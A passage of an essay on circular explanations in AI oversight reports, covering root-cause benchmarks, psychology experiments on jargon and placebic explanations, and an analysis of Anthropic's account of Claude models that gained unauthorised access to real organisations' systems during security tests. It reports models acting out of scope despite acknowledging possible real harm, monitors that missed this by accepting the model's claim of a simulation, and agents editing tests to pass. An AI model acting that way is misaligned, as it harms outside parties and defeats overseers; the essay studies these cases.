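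Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending three related concepts (situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation) by arguing that researchers can measure them and distinguish them from performance. Complacency itself has also had defenders. Okumura (2026) recounts in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained complacency by how people divide their attention.

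These replies show that "complacency" can refer to something real, but they don't help an investigator whose only evidence of it is the missed check. That investigator would need separate evidence, perhaps a record of how often the crew looked at the same instrument on earlier flights.

### Root causes that repeat the outage

The most direct evidence of restatement in machine-written reports comes from cloud computing. Cloud companies publish reviews of their outages, written by the engineers who dealt with them. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 of these reviews from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed any sentences that revealed the cause, gave eight language models the title and a short summary of each incident, and compared the root causes the models proposed with those the engineers had reported.

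The engineers often write a root cause in the form "A due to B", where A is the consequence people noticed and B is what produced it. Tran and colleagues found that models tend to reproduce A, which is usually in the summary, and miss B. In July 2022, for example, customers of two Google services could not attach files to their support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. A model gave the cause as a failure of the file upload function, probably due to a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". The upload failure is the symptom, and the rest of the answer covers most of the places where such a service can break. The model's description of the repair was just as uninformative, listing only identifying the root cause and implementing a fix.

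This answer still scored well, because the benchmark's automatic scores measure how closely a text resembles the reference. The problem is worse when the reference itself restates the impact. On 27 April 2022, Gmail delivered some messages late. In the first 20 words of its 53-word statement of the root cause, Google said that engineers often change configurations and that one such change had affected how Gmail manages traffic. Of the other 33 words, 29 repeat the report's description of the impact, which was that some customers received email late and that Google's systems rejected some incoming messages with a request to retry.

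We can calculate what this does to ROUGE-L, one of the scores in the benchmark. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words, the model's answer has *m* and the reference has *n*, the usual balanced version of the score is

F = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

Suppose a model copies only the 29 words about the impact. Then *L* and *m* are both 29, *n* is 53, and the score is 58/82, or about 0.71. Suppose another model answers "A configuration change disrupted how Gmail routes traffic", which is correct. Five of its eight words appear in the reference in the same order, so it scores 10/61, or about 0.16. The answer with no cause in it scores more than four times as high as the correct one. The models in the benchmark saw a condensed summary instead of the impact statement, so they could not copy it this exactly, and the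 real distortion is probably smaller.

A score based on meaning has much the same weakness, because two sentences about late email resemble each other in meaning as well as in wording. Tran and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. Each model's top-ranked root causes averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 on each of the five systems. But when the researchers read 375 root causes from three of the models, they judged only 99 (26 per cent) correct, and only seven of those matched the reference precisely.

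Among the 276 wrong answers, Tran and colleagues found 84 with invented facts and 73 with errors of reasoning. In 16 cases the model declined to name a cause, and they classed the other 103 as unknown errors. They did not count restatements separately, so their finding that models repeat A and miss B rests on their reading of the answers, and we can't tell how common the fault is.

A summary that mentions only late email does not include the cause, so a model given this task has to guess, restate the summary or decline to answer. Tran and colleagues count declining as a wrong answer, which is a questionable incentive if the aim is reports people can trust.

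### Explanations by models with more evidence

More evidence does not solve the problem. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models the alerts that followed a fault in one of two cloud applications, and information about how the application's parts were connected. A fault in one part often produces alerts in another. The best model named the right part and the right type of fault among its three guesses in 36 per cent of cases on the smaller application and 9 per cent on the larger one. Random guessing would have achieved about 6 per cent and 0.4 per cent.

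Riddell and colleagues checked the location and type of fault in the answers directly, rather than scoring the answers by their resemblance to a reference text, which they say can hide a partly wrong diagnosis. They also had another model, GPT-5, label 3,073 records of the models' reasoning with 16 kinds of failure. One kind, "confused provenance", is blaming the component where a symptom appears instead of the symptom's source, the same mistake as naming a symptom as the root cause. Others are putting the cause after its effect and claiming a causal link that neither the alerts nor the connections support. The most widespread failures were in individual hypotheses, such as invented evidence, weak evidence and unsupported links. A record contained about five kinds of failure on average.

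Surprisingly, models that blamed the symptom were somewhat more likely to be right. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their method, which required each model to offer three hypotheses and gave credit if any was correct. A model with a good first hypothesis could add two poor ones that blamed symptoms and still get credit, so the result doesn't show that the mistake is harmless. Models that fixed on one hypothesis too early or chose evidence arbitrarily were much less likely to succeed, by at least 45 per cent in relative terms, but these are also only associations.

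In another experiment, Riddell and colleagues withheld one type of alert at a time. Removing the alerts about calls between services often improved the diagnoses, and raised the share of fully correct ones by up to 7 percentage points. After reading the records, the researchers thought the models had followed the calls too closely and ignored other connections, such as which services ran on which machine. It is easy to mistake a record of calls between services for an account of what caused a failure.

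A more promising approach is to let the agent test its explanations. *Beyond the Black Box* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts the settings of a solver, a program that searches for the best schedule or plan among a vast number of possibilities. An earlier agent had only read the solver's logs, and it often invented causes that could not be established from them. For example, it concluded that one kind of search step had taken 16.86 seconds, because the log lines about those steps ran from 1.34 to 18.20 seconds. The agent presented a chronology as a causal explanation, even though the solver was also doing other work in that period and its log never records how long those steps take.

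The newer agent has to explain why it expects a change of settings to help and predict what will appear in the next log. In most of the sessions Luo and colleagues examined, it also had to record afterwards whether the prediction held. Of the 2,505 verdicts they could classify, 1,582 were "refuted", 750 "confirmed" and 173 "unexplained". So nearly two thirds of the hypotheses failed by the agent's own account, and only the next run could separate them from the rest.

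Experts then compared 60 of the verdicts, and the explanations attached to them, with the logs. The logs supported 45, contradicted nine, and had insufficient evidence to judge the other six. In one contradicted case, the agent had predicted that each step of the search would take less time. The run was faster, so the agent recorded the prediction as confirmed. But the run was faster because it took fewer steps, and the time per step had more than doubled, from 0.338 to 0.784 milliseconds. The agent had treated the result it was explaining as evidence for its explanation, as a writer does when they infer a goal from the act it is supposed to explain. Some of the explanations with insufficient evidence attributed an effect to individual settings when several settings had produced it together.

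Luo and colleagues took ten verdicts from each of six collections of problems, regardless of each collection's size, so the figure of 45 out of 60 does not estimate how often such agents are right. "Supported" here means only that the evidence agreed with the prediction, not that anyone had confirmed what happened inside the solver.

One of the agent's experiments shows how to get from a list of conditions to a cause. The agent had raised a setting that controls "cuts" (extra constraints that narrow the search) both at the start of the search and later on. The solving time fell to 484.5 seconds, but either kind of cut could have been responsible. The agent reasoned that if the early cuts were responsible, keeping only those should leave the time near 485 seconds. With only the early cuts the solver took 568 seconds, and with only the later ones it took 60.5. The gain therefore came from the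 later cuts, and adding the early ones had cancelled most of it.

### What people ask for

Models may leave out doubts about causes partly because of how people phrase their requests. Okumura gave four leading models six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. In one scenario, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents to cut meetings. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation such as this one. Depending on the model, 92 to 100 per cent of responses were cautious when the prompt asked for an academic examination, but only 7 to 18 per cent were when it asked for management advice on the same data.

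Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge the matter. In the other five, users asked what to recommend or how to justify it, and only one of 200 responses was cautious. This suggests that the wording of the question matters but does not establish it, because Okumura noticed the difference only after seeing the results and the scenarios also differed in content. In a second experiment, Okumura followed each piece of advice with a request to reconsider it "from the perspective of causal relationships". Where the original advice had lacked caution, the reconsidered advice named an alternative explanation in 71 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

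The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a practical setting. The academic prompt also told the models to examine the data for causal relationships, which is what Okumura was measuring. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the tested models, also did the scoring, although Okumura checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 90 per cent of them. A safer conclusion is that these models name rival causes when prompted to consider causation, but rarely do so when asked for a recommendation.

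Many oversight reports are meant to include a recommendation. A form with one box for the root cause and another for the proposed fix looks more like Okumura's requests for advice than like the academic prompt. Nobody in this study tested such forms. Adding a question about rival causes would take very little effort, though it would not show the team which cause was the real one.

### Anthropic's explanations of its own incidents

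Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open. The company relied heavily on language models to search the records and grade what they contained.

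In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already given an explanation, that Claude largely believed the systems were part of a simulation. The evidence was mostly that the models had called the systems simulated in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew the strong form of this explanation, writing that it should not have made such claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

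The July explanation resembles a goal inferred from the act, except that Anthropic inferred a belief from the model's own commentary. It is better than Report 1, the invented report that cited only the agent's priority, because it makes a prediction. If the model acted as it did because it believed the systems were simulated, evidence that they were real should change its behaviour. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means going back to a point in the record, editing what the model sees there and letting it continue many times.

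It did this with Claude Mythos 5, at a point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. With signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent without them. But it went on to act outside the test in about 45 per cent of continuations with or without those signs. Only a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from following the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of continuations. The July explanation was partly right, because certainty made a difference, but it left out that the model could acknowledge a serious possibility of real harm and carry on.

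Anthropic's new explanation is that the incidents reflect "recklessness" and "biased reasoning". It defines recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Saying that the model persisted despite possible harm because it was reckless therefore restates the behaviour, just as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" restates that opium causes sleep. The word is still useful as a description, and Anthropic checked whether the behaviour recurs. In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. These results help to predict which models will cause trouble, but they don't explain why.

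There is more evidence for "biased reasoning". Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had recognised only 1 per cent as real. It had described 72 per cent as simulated and had not addressed whether the rest was real. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies were asked directly and the original model was only thinking aloud. But Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model directly whether its actions might affect real systems. It often said yes around the time it chose its plan, and much less often later. This suggests that something in the earlier part of the run distorted its judgement.

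Anthropic also applied its natural language autoencoders to the run, but it concedes that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may describe only the text the model was writing.

Anthropic also hypothesises that the model continued a course of action mainly because it was already taking it, which sounds like a pure restatement. Anthropic ran a useful test of this by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 per cent after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The test shows that the reminder works and that its effect fades quickly, but any text between the reminder and the decision might weaken it. To show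 that the model's own activity matters, Anthropic would have to compare it with the same amount of neutral text.

In July, Anthropic suggested that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. If the effect of a reminder halves within three turns, as the same result suggests, that looks optimistic for Mythos 5, whose run lasted almost 1,900 actions. But an instruction in the original prompt may have more effect than a later reminder, so a clearer prompt is still worth testing.

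An internal research model stopped by itself after recognising the name of a real company, and in July Anthropic cautiously noted that this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. When Anthropic later reran the model from that point in the run, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of continuations. It never stopped when the company's name was fictitious, and always stopped when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real. The real name may therefore have contributed to the original decision, but saying that the model recognised the company and then stopped makes the link look much more dependable than it was.

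This model's assigned target had shut down automatically during the run, so the model could no longer complete its task. In the most useful test for this model, Anthropic added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every continuation from the point where the model found its target gone, it gave up within four turns. From a later point, after it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up in 40 per cent of continuations. Like Report 3's result about the sentence on green tests, this result identifies something a team can change and shows how much difference the change makes.

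No such experiment is needed to show that the open internet connection was a cause, because the models could not have reached outside systems from a sealed environment. But the connection does not explain why a model that could reach those systems acted as it did. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and reports that it found no definitive root cause. This is better than listing "bias" as the cause, which would only restate the behaviour.

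Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking seems doubtful for explaining why a model acted. Resampling from an edited record can show whether a suspected cause makes a difference, although the setup is artificial and a model may continue harmful behaviour simply because the record already contains some. Written reasoning can also mislead automated overseers as well as people. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

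## Do readers notice when an explanation is circular?

A restatement in an oversight report does little harm if readers recognise it. Psychologists call such statements circular explanations and have studied them for decades, mostly with science questions and readers untrained in the subject. Readers usually notice the circularity when the wording is plain, but are less critical when the same sentence contains a technical term.

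Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, cite experiments in which three-year-olds chose non-circular explanations over circular ones. Judging a single explanation is harder. Psychologists told 8- and 10-year-olds, for example, that pangolins climb trees because there are trees nearby to climb. The children rated such answers below real explanations, but usually still as passable. Those who rated them lower later took home more fact cards about the animals. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people stop looking once they think they have an answer.

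### Crushed candy

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, nine with 6,698 participants in total, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. One question was why some candy gives off sparks of light when crushed. The plain circular answer only repeated the question: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version added that charged leptons (a family of particles that includes the electron) collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third version replaced the plain words with jargon: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released".

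Each participant read one explanation of each kind, about three different phenomena, and rated how satisfying and comprehensible each explanation was on seven-point scales. Two further experiments repeated this with better explanations. For example, the complete explanation of the candy described how crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, whose discharges lead to visible light. The table shows how many points jargon added to or subtracted from the average rating.

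| Type of explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Changes of 0.10 or less could be chance. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it never made an explanation easier to understand. Length cannot explain all of the increase in satisfaction, because the versions with replaced words were as short as the plain ones.

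The effect is also limited. Circular explanations with jargon still averaged below the midpoint of the scale, so on average readers did not mistake them for good ones. The added jargon closed less than half of the gap between plain circular explanations and plain complete ones.

Cruz and Lombrozo also tested invented words, because real jargon might have made the explanations less circular. A collision of charged particles, for example, is an event that the question does not mention, and it might be the first step of a real explanation. In one experiment they scrambled the letters of the real terms, so that an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases referred to "dryholysis" and "egenacidosis". In another they put made-up words such as "bensatonicity" into fake social media posts. Readers could not learn anything about chemistry or cells from these words, but the words still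 made circular explanations more satisfying to them.

### Filling the gap

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation when it is written plainly, but assume that an unfamiliar technical term fills the gap when one is included. A complete explanation has no such gap, so adding the term only makes the text harder to read.

To test this, they asked participants how far each explanation had gaps, meaning that it lacked information needed for a complete explanation. Jargon made circular explanations seem less gappy, and had a weaker effect on complete ones. The researchers then estimated how much of the rise in satisfaction went through this change, a method known as mediation analysis. In the experiment with fake posts, jargon lowered the rating for gaps by 0.44 points, and each point fewer on that rating went with 0.65 points more satisfaction. The estimated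 effect through perceived gaps is the product of the two:

(−0.44) × (−0.65) ≈ 0.29.

After subtracting this, the remaining effect was almost exactly zero. In an earlier experiment with real jargon, perceived gaps accounted for 0.48 points of the effect and left another 0.37 unexplained.

This arithmetic is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people rated gaps and satisfaction one after the other. Someone who likes an explanation for any reason may report fewer gaps in it, which would produce similar numbers even if perceived gaps had no influence on satisfaction.

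There is better evidence against the rival account that jargon satisfies readers simply by making the writer seem more expert. Jargon made the writers of complete explanations seem more expert too, but it did not make those explanations more satisfying.

### Two remedies

If readers overlook gaps, drawing attention to the gaps should help. Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of doing this, both from research on the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original procedure, in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood things like zippers and can openers. People rated their understanding lower after writing out, step by step, how a few of these objects worked.

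The first remedy was a follow-up question. Participants read an explanation of why scented candles cause bladder cancer, for example, and then had to spend at least 30 seconds answering "How do dangerous chemicals induce changes in cell replication?" Only the complete explanation contained the answer. Participants then rated the original explanation again. For circular explanations, the published coefficients imply that jargon raised ratings by about 0.95 points before the question and about 0.55 after it.

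Only about half of that change came from lower satisfaction with the jargon versions, which fell by about 0.22 points. The rest seems to have come from satisfaction with the plain circular versions, which rose by nearly as much when it should not have risen. The question may have given readers a hint, since it mentions dangerous chemicals and the plain explanation of the candles does not.

The second remedy worked better. Participants read circular explanations, wrote their own answers to the same questions, presumably with difficulty, and rated the originals again. Satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for the jargon versions and rose by 0.13 for the plain ones. This reduced the advantage of jargon from about 1.1 points to 0.5 but did not eliminate it.

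Participants also expected to write better explanations after reading jargon than after reading a plain version. But only 22 per cent of the serious attempts written after reading jargon still contained any. Another 421 people then rated the explanations. Those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those written after reading a plain version, while those that dropped it did not score detectably higher. The people who kept the jargon may have been better writers in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the jargon. Still, it suggests that jargon can impress people who never saw the original text, such as a manager who reads only the summary of an audit.

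### The photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons. The researchers asked 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier to let them go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some also heard "because I have to make copies". The researchers called the last kind of reason "placebic" because it has the form of a reason but contains no information.

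When the favour was small, 60 per cent of people agreed when given no reason, 93 per cent when given a reason that only restated the request, and 94 per cent when given a real one. When the favour was large, the figures were 24, 24 and 42 per cent. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request when little is at stake, and consider its content when agreeing would take some effort.

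Popular accounts often omit the second half of this result and claim that "because" persuades people whatever follows it. A blog post on these accounts, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), also shows how uncertain the first half is. The gap between 60 and 93 per cent comes from two groups of only 15 people each, so the difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of about 14. The claim that the placebic reason works better for small favours than for large ones rests on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19, which could easily be due to chance.

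Folkes used a similar procedure in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985) and did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was something the requester could control, such as not wanting to wait, than when it was feeling sick, so they were apparently paying attention to the reason's content. Her wording differed from the original. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which may well be true but is a much weaker claim than the popular one.

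Even if the result were solid, it would be weak evidence about how people judge explanations. Letting a stranger copy five pages is a small favour, and a person can grant it without thinking that "I have to make copies" explains anything. Cruz and Lombrozo asked far larger samples of people directly what they thought of an explanation, so their experiments are a better guide to how people read reports.

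### Brain areas and labels

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues studied explanations of psychological findings. According to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), good explanations gave a mechanism for the finding, bad ones repeated it in other words, and each kind came with or without superfluous neuroscience. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor wrote in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) that the neuroscience was irrelevant mainly because it restated what the description already contained. The 81 novices in the first experiment found explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, and it helped the bad explanations most. Students taking a neuroscience course responded similarly, but experts in neuroscience did not.

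A label can have a similar effect, even when the explanation doesn't mention brain areas. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found in 2017 that people prefer explanations that name a category, even if the name is made up, and suggested that readers take the name as a sign of some underlying cause. Hemmatian and Sloman argued in 2018 that the effect depends on whether other people use the label, because readers then assume that somebody in the community knows more. If an audit attributes an edited test to "reward hacking", the reader may similarly assume that the term refers to a known cause, or that specialists understand it.

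A category label isn't always circular. Saying that an animal flies because it is a bird gives some information, since not everything that flies is a bird. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, therefore used labels whose definition is the very thing to be explained. Students in Chile and Russia rated three kinds of sentence, such as these:

- **Open tautology:** Alcohol promotes cancer because it is a substance that promotes cancer.
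- **Hidden tautology:** Alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen.
- **Real explanation:** Alcohol promotes cancer because its metabolic products damage the DNA in cells.

Hiding a tautology behind a technical word made it noticeably more satisfying, though less so than a real explanation. On a seven-point scale, plain tautologies averaged about 3.2 in Chile and 2.7 in Russia, those with a technical word about 4.1 and 4.5, and real explanations about 5.5 in both countries.

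Aslanov and Guerra found no detectable difference in the word's appeal between students who could pick its correct definition and students who could not. This is only weak evidence that knowing the meaning doesn't reduce the appeal, because they estimated from simulations that their study had about a one in ten chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

A second paper by Aslanov and Guerra (2024), *Tautological formal explanations are satisfactory regardless of prior knowledge*, reports a more direct test, in which 31 students saw the definition of each label on the same screen as the hidden tautology. The students still rated the hidden tautologies almost a point higher than the open ones. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from reading the definitions, which accompanied only the hidden tautologies. But the result does suggest that seeing a label's definition is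 not enough to make the circularity obvious.

### What readers can learn from a circular explanation

Meyer and Keil argue that the sense of insight is not wholly an illusion. They compared two circular answers to the question of how vocal cords change pitch. The first is that they make the voice sound higher or lower, and the second is that they modulate the frequency of vibrations passing through the air. The second is circular because, in physics, changing pitch means changing frequency. But readers learn from it that a good explanation should say how vocal cords alter vibrations, and they can start looking for parts that might do that. A non-circular answer is that muscles in the throat stretch or shorten the cords.

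In one experiment, 260 people rated explanations of four systems for insight on a 100-point scale. Circular explanations in lower-level terms scored about 12 points higher than circular explanations in everyday terms, and real explanations scored about 20 points higher. In a second experiment, 89 people rated only the lower-level circular explanations. Those who found them more insightful also thought that they would help more in the search for further information (a correlation of 0.42) and that they did more to narrow down the possible mechanisms (0.50).

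These are beliefs about usefulness, since nobody in the experiment searched for anything. Meyer and Keil list that as a test still to do. They also found no sign that people who already knew the lower-level description were less impressed by it. They take this as support for their view, because those people were not learning a new fact. But only 32 of the 178 ratings came from people with that knowledge, and they reported having it after reading the explanation.

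Meyer and Keil give an example where such a hint would mislead. A refrigerator cools air by slowing the air's particles, but thinking about individual particles is a poor way to find out how a refrigerator works. Participants rated the refrigerator explanations as less insightful than the others, which might mean they can sometimes tell a useful hint from a useless one.

The two accounts are compatible, but Meyer and Keil's cannot explain everything that Cruz and Lombrozo found. Readers cannot learn where to look for a cause from the word "bensatonicity"; at most, they might infer that the cause is something technical. Even when a circular explanation contains a useful hint, as "dormitive virtue" did, the reader still lacks the answer.

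Similar cases are easy to construct for AI. "The agent edited the test because the model gave a high probability to the tokens that make up the edit" is a lower-level restatement, since language models choose their output by assigning probabilities to tokens. As in the refrigerator example, something similar is true of nearly everything the agent does. "The agent edited the test because its internal representation of the task shifted towards passing" might be more useful if it leads somebody to examine the model's activations.

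### Readers of AI reports

None of these experiments tested engineers, auditors or regulators, or used reports about AI agents, but some of the reasoning should still apply. Report 1's claim that the agent put passing the tests above fixing the fault is fairly easy to recognise as circular. Attributing the edit to "proxy-objective prioritisation in the agent's policy" adds no information, but a reader who does not know the terms may assume that they refer to an identified mechanism.

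Technical readers may be harder to impress. Weisberg's experts were, and Cruz and Lombrozo expect informed or sceptical readers to respond differently, because the effect probably depends on trusting that the jargon is legitimate and relevant. But an engineer who knows the test framework well may know little about activations, and the managers and regulators who read the same report may know little about either. Experts also overestimate how well they can explain things, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*.

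The explanations in these experiments were also short, often a single sentence. In an actual report, the stated cause appears among pages of accurate detail, such as times, file names and quotations from the log. The detail might help readers see that the cause adds nothing, or it might make them trust the whole report. Researchers have come somewhat closer to this situation by giving users placebic explanations of an AI system's decisions.

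It is also unclear how much a half-point difference in satisfaction would affect what a team does, because Cruz and Lombrozo measured judgements, not decisions. *The Message or the Messenger* (2025) gives some reason to think that satisfaction affects decisions. In three studies with mock jurors, people who were more satisfied with an expert's explanation were more likely to reach a verdict in line with the testimony. A juror who already thinks the defendant guilty might find the expert more satisfying for that reason, so the third study varied how satisfying the explanation was while keeping its conclusion the same. The more satisfying version made the witness seem more expert, which in turn predicted verdicts that agreed with the testimony.

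An explanation can also make people more confident that the thing explained is true. Tešić and Hahn (2023) found this effect in a series of experiments reported in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*. It occurred partly because giving an explanation made the explainer seem more reliable. The experiments did not test circular explanations, but if these have the same effect, they could make readers less likely to check whether the agent did what the report describes.

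The two remedies take so little effort that reviewers could try them on oversight reports before anyone has tested them there. A reviewer could put the report aside and write down in plain words why the agent edited the test, or answer a follow-up question, such as what would have had to be different for the agent to leave the test alone. Only Report 2 contains an answer to that question that the team can check.

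## Do users of AI systems tell useful explanations from empty ones?

Researchers can ask people what they think of an AI system's explanation, and can also watch whether they follow the system's advice, catch its mistakes, or later manage the same task without help. Users often reject obvious nonsense. They have more trouble spotting an explanation that is fluent and true but only repeats what they already know, and they may rate it about as highly as a useful one.

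### The placebic control

The first such study of AI was modelled on the photocopier experiment on empty reasons. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people with a background in IT use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones (for example, that the app used the mother's details to calculate her calorie needs), and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm".

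On most of the trust questions, the median answer was 3 out of 5 without explanations and at least 4 with either kind of explanation. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other two groups did. The groups are so small that if placebic text made no difference and four people out of 20 happened to want the salad, all four would end up in the same group about 9 per cent of the time. The placebic text was not quite empty either, because it included a promise of the "best result" from the recommended meal, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

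What has lasted from this study is its control condition. Suppose that trust is one point higher with real explanations than with none. That difference has two parts:

real − none = (real − placebic) + (placebic − none).

An explanation's effect on users comes partly from its content and partly from the mere presence of explanatory text. A study that only compares real explanations with no explanation cannot separate the two. If a company reports that engineers trust its agent more when a diagnosis accompanies each failure, diagnoses that only restated the agent's behaviour might have had the same effect.

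A study still needs a group that sees no explanations, to show whether placebic text helps users, hinders them or has no effect. The placebic text should resemble the real explanations in length and layout, or the difference in their effects will be partly due to length.

### Chess puzzles and pensions

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain information a person can reuse. They recruited online workers to learn two chess tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (attacking a piece that shields a more valuable one). Each person had up to ten practice puzzles, then five test puzzles.

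When someone made a wrong move in practice, an assistant recommended the right one. One group saw only this recommendation. The placebic group also read a comment such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the assistant always recommended the best move. For the same puzzle, the actionable group read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". No group had any help in the test.

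The score for a puzzle was 1/√(*moves* × *seconds*), so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest. Every puzzle needed at least two moves. The last column of the table shows how long a two-move solution would take to earn each average test score.

| Group | People in the test analysis | Practice score | Test score | Equivalent time in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 | 41 seconds |
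| Placebic | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 | 48 seconds |
| Actionable | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 30 seconds |

In the test, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group (*p* = 0.024), but its lead over the group without explanations was not significant. During practice, when the explanations were on the screen, the placebic group had the highest average and did significantly better than the group without explanations, although its comments contained nothing about chess. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the comments made people more confident. If performance had been measured only during practice, the empty explanations would have looked useful.

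Afterwards, 96 people rated their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the assistant and the explanatory power of what it told them. The groups did not differ detectably on any of these ratings. The researchers had expected placebic comments to please people more than no comments, but this did not happen. They think the comments may have annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

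The chess results have two weaknesses. First, the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. This removed 12 of the 37 people in the actionable group but only 6 of the 31 in the placebic group, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Second, failing to find a difference in satisfaction does not show that the groups were equally satisfied.

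Their next study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), is stronger. It asked 189 people, in three groups of 63, to choose the best age for members of imaginary households to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable explanation was that this person would live long and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. Participants then answered ten new cases without explanations.

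In these new cases, people's answers were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. The actionable group clearly did better than the placebic group (*p* = 0.0025). Its lead in years over the group without explanations was uncertain (*p* = 0.073), but it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either other group. A separate test indicated that the errors of the placebic group and the group without explanations were equivalent to within half a year.

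The ratings gave little sign that users could tell useful explanations from empty ones. Satisfaction with the assistant was equivalent in the two explanation groups, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. But two of the three statements behind that rating are about enjoying the assistant or working with it, and only one mentions its explanations. The actionable group gave somewhat higher ratings on statements about whether the explanations had helped, though the study was too small to confirm that difference or rule it out. So it seems too strong to say that these users could not tell the two kinds apart.

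Ratings were more closely related to how well people did. People with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice (satisfaction and error correlated at −0.39) and rated the explanations as more powerful (−0.32). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people judge an explanation partly by their own success.

### Wrong advice

According to Shymanski and colleagues, *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) found that neither users' opinions of explanations nor tests of how well users understand the system are good predictors of how well person and system perform together. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether or not it was right, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

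The advice can matter more than the explanation that comes with it. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 people to rate how sure they were that each of ten health claims was true or false. An AI fact-checker then gave its verdict, which was wrong for five of the claims, and people rated the claims again. One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw a bad explanation, which was vague, was irrelevant or supported the opposite conclusion, and a third saw the verdict with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

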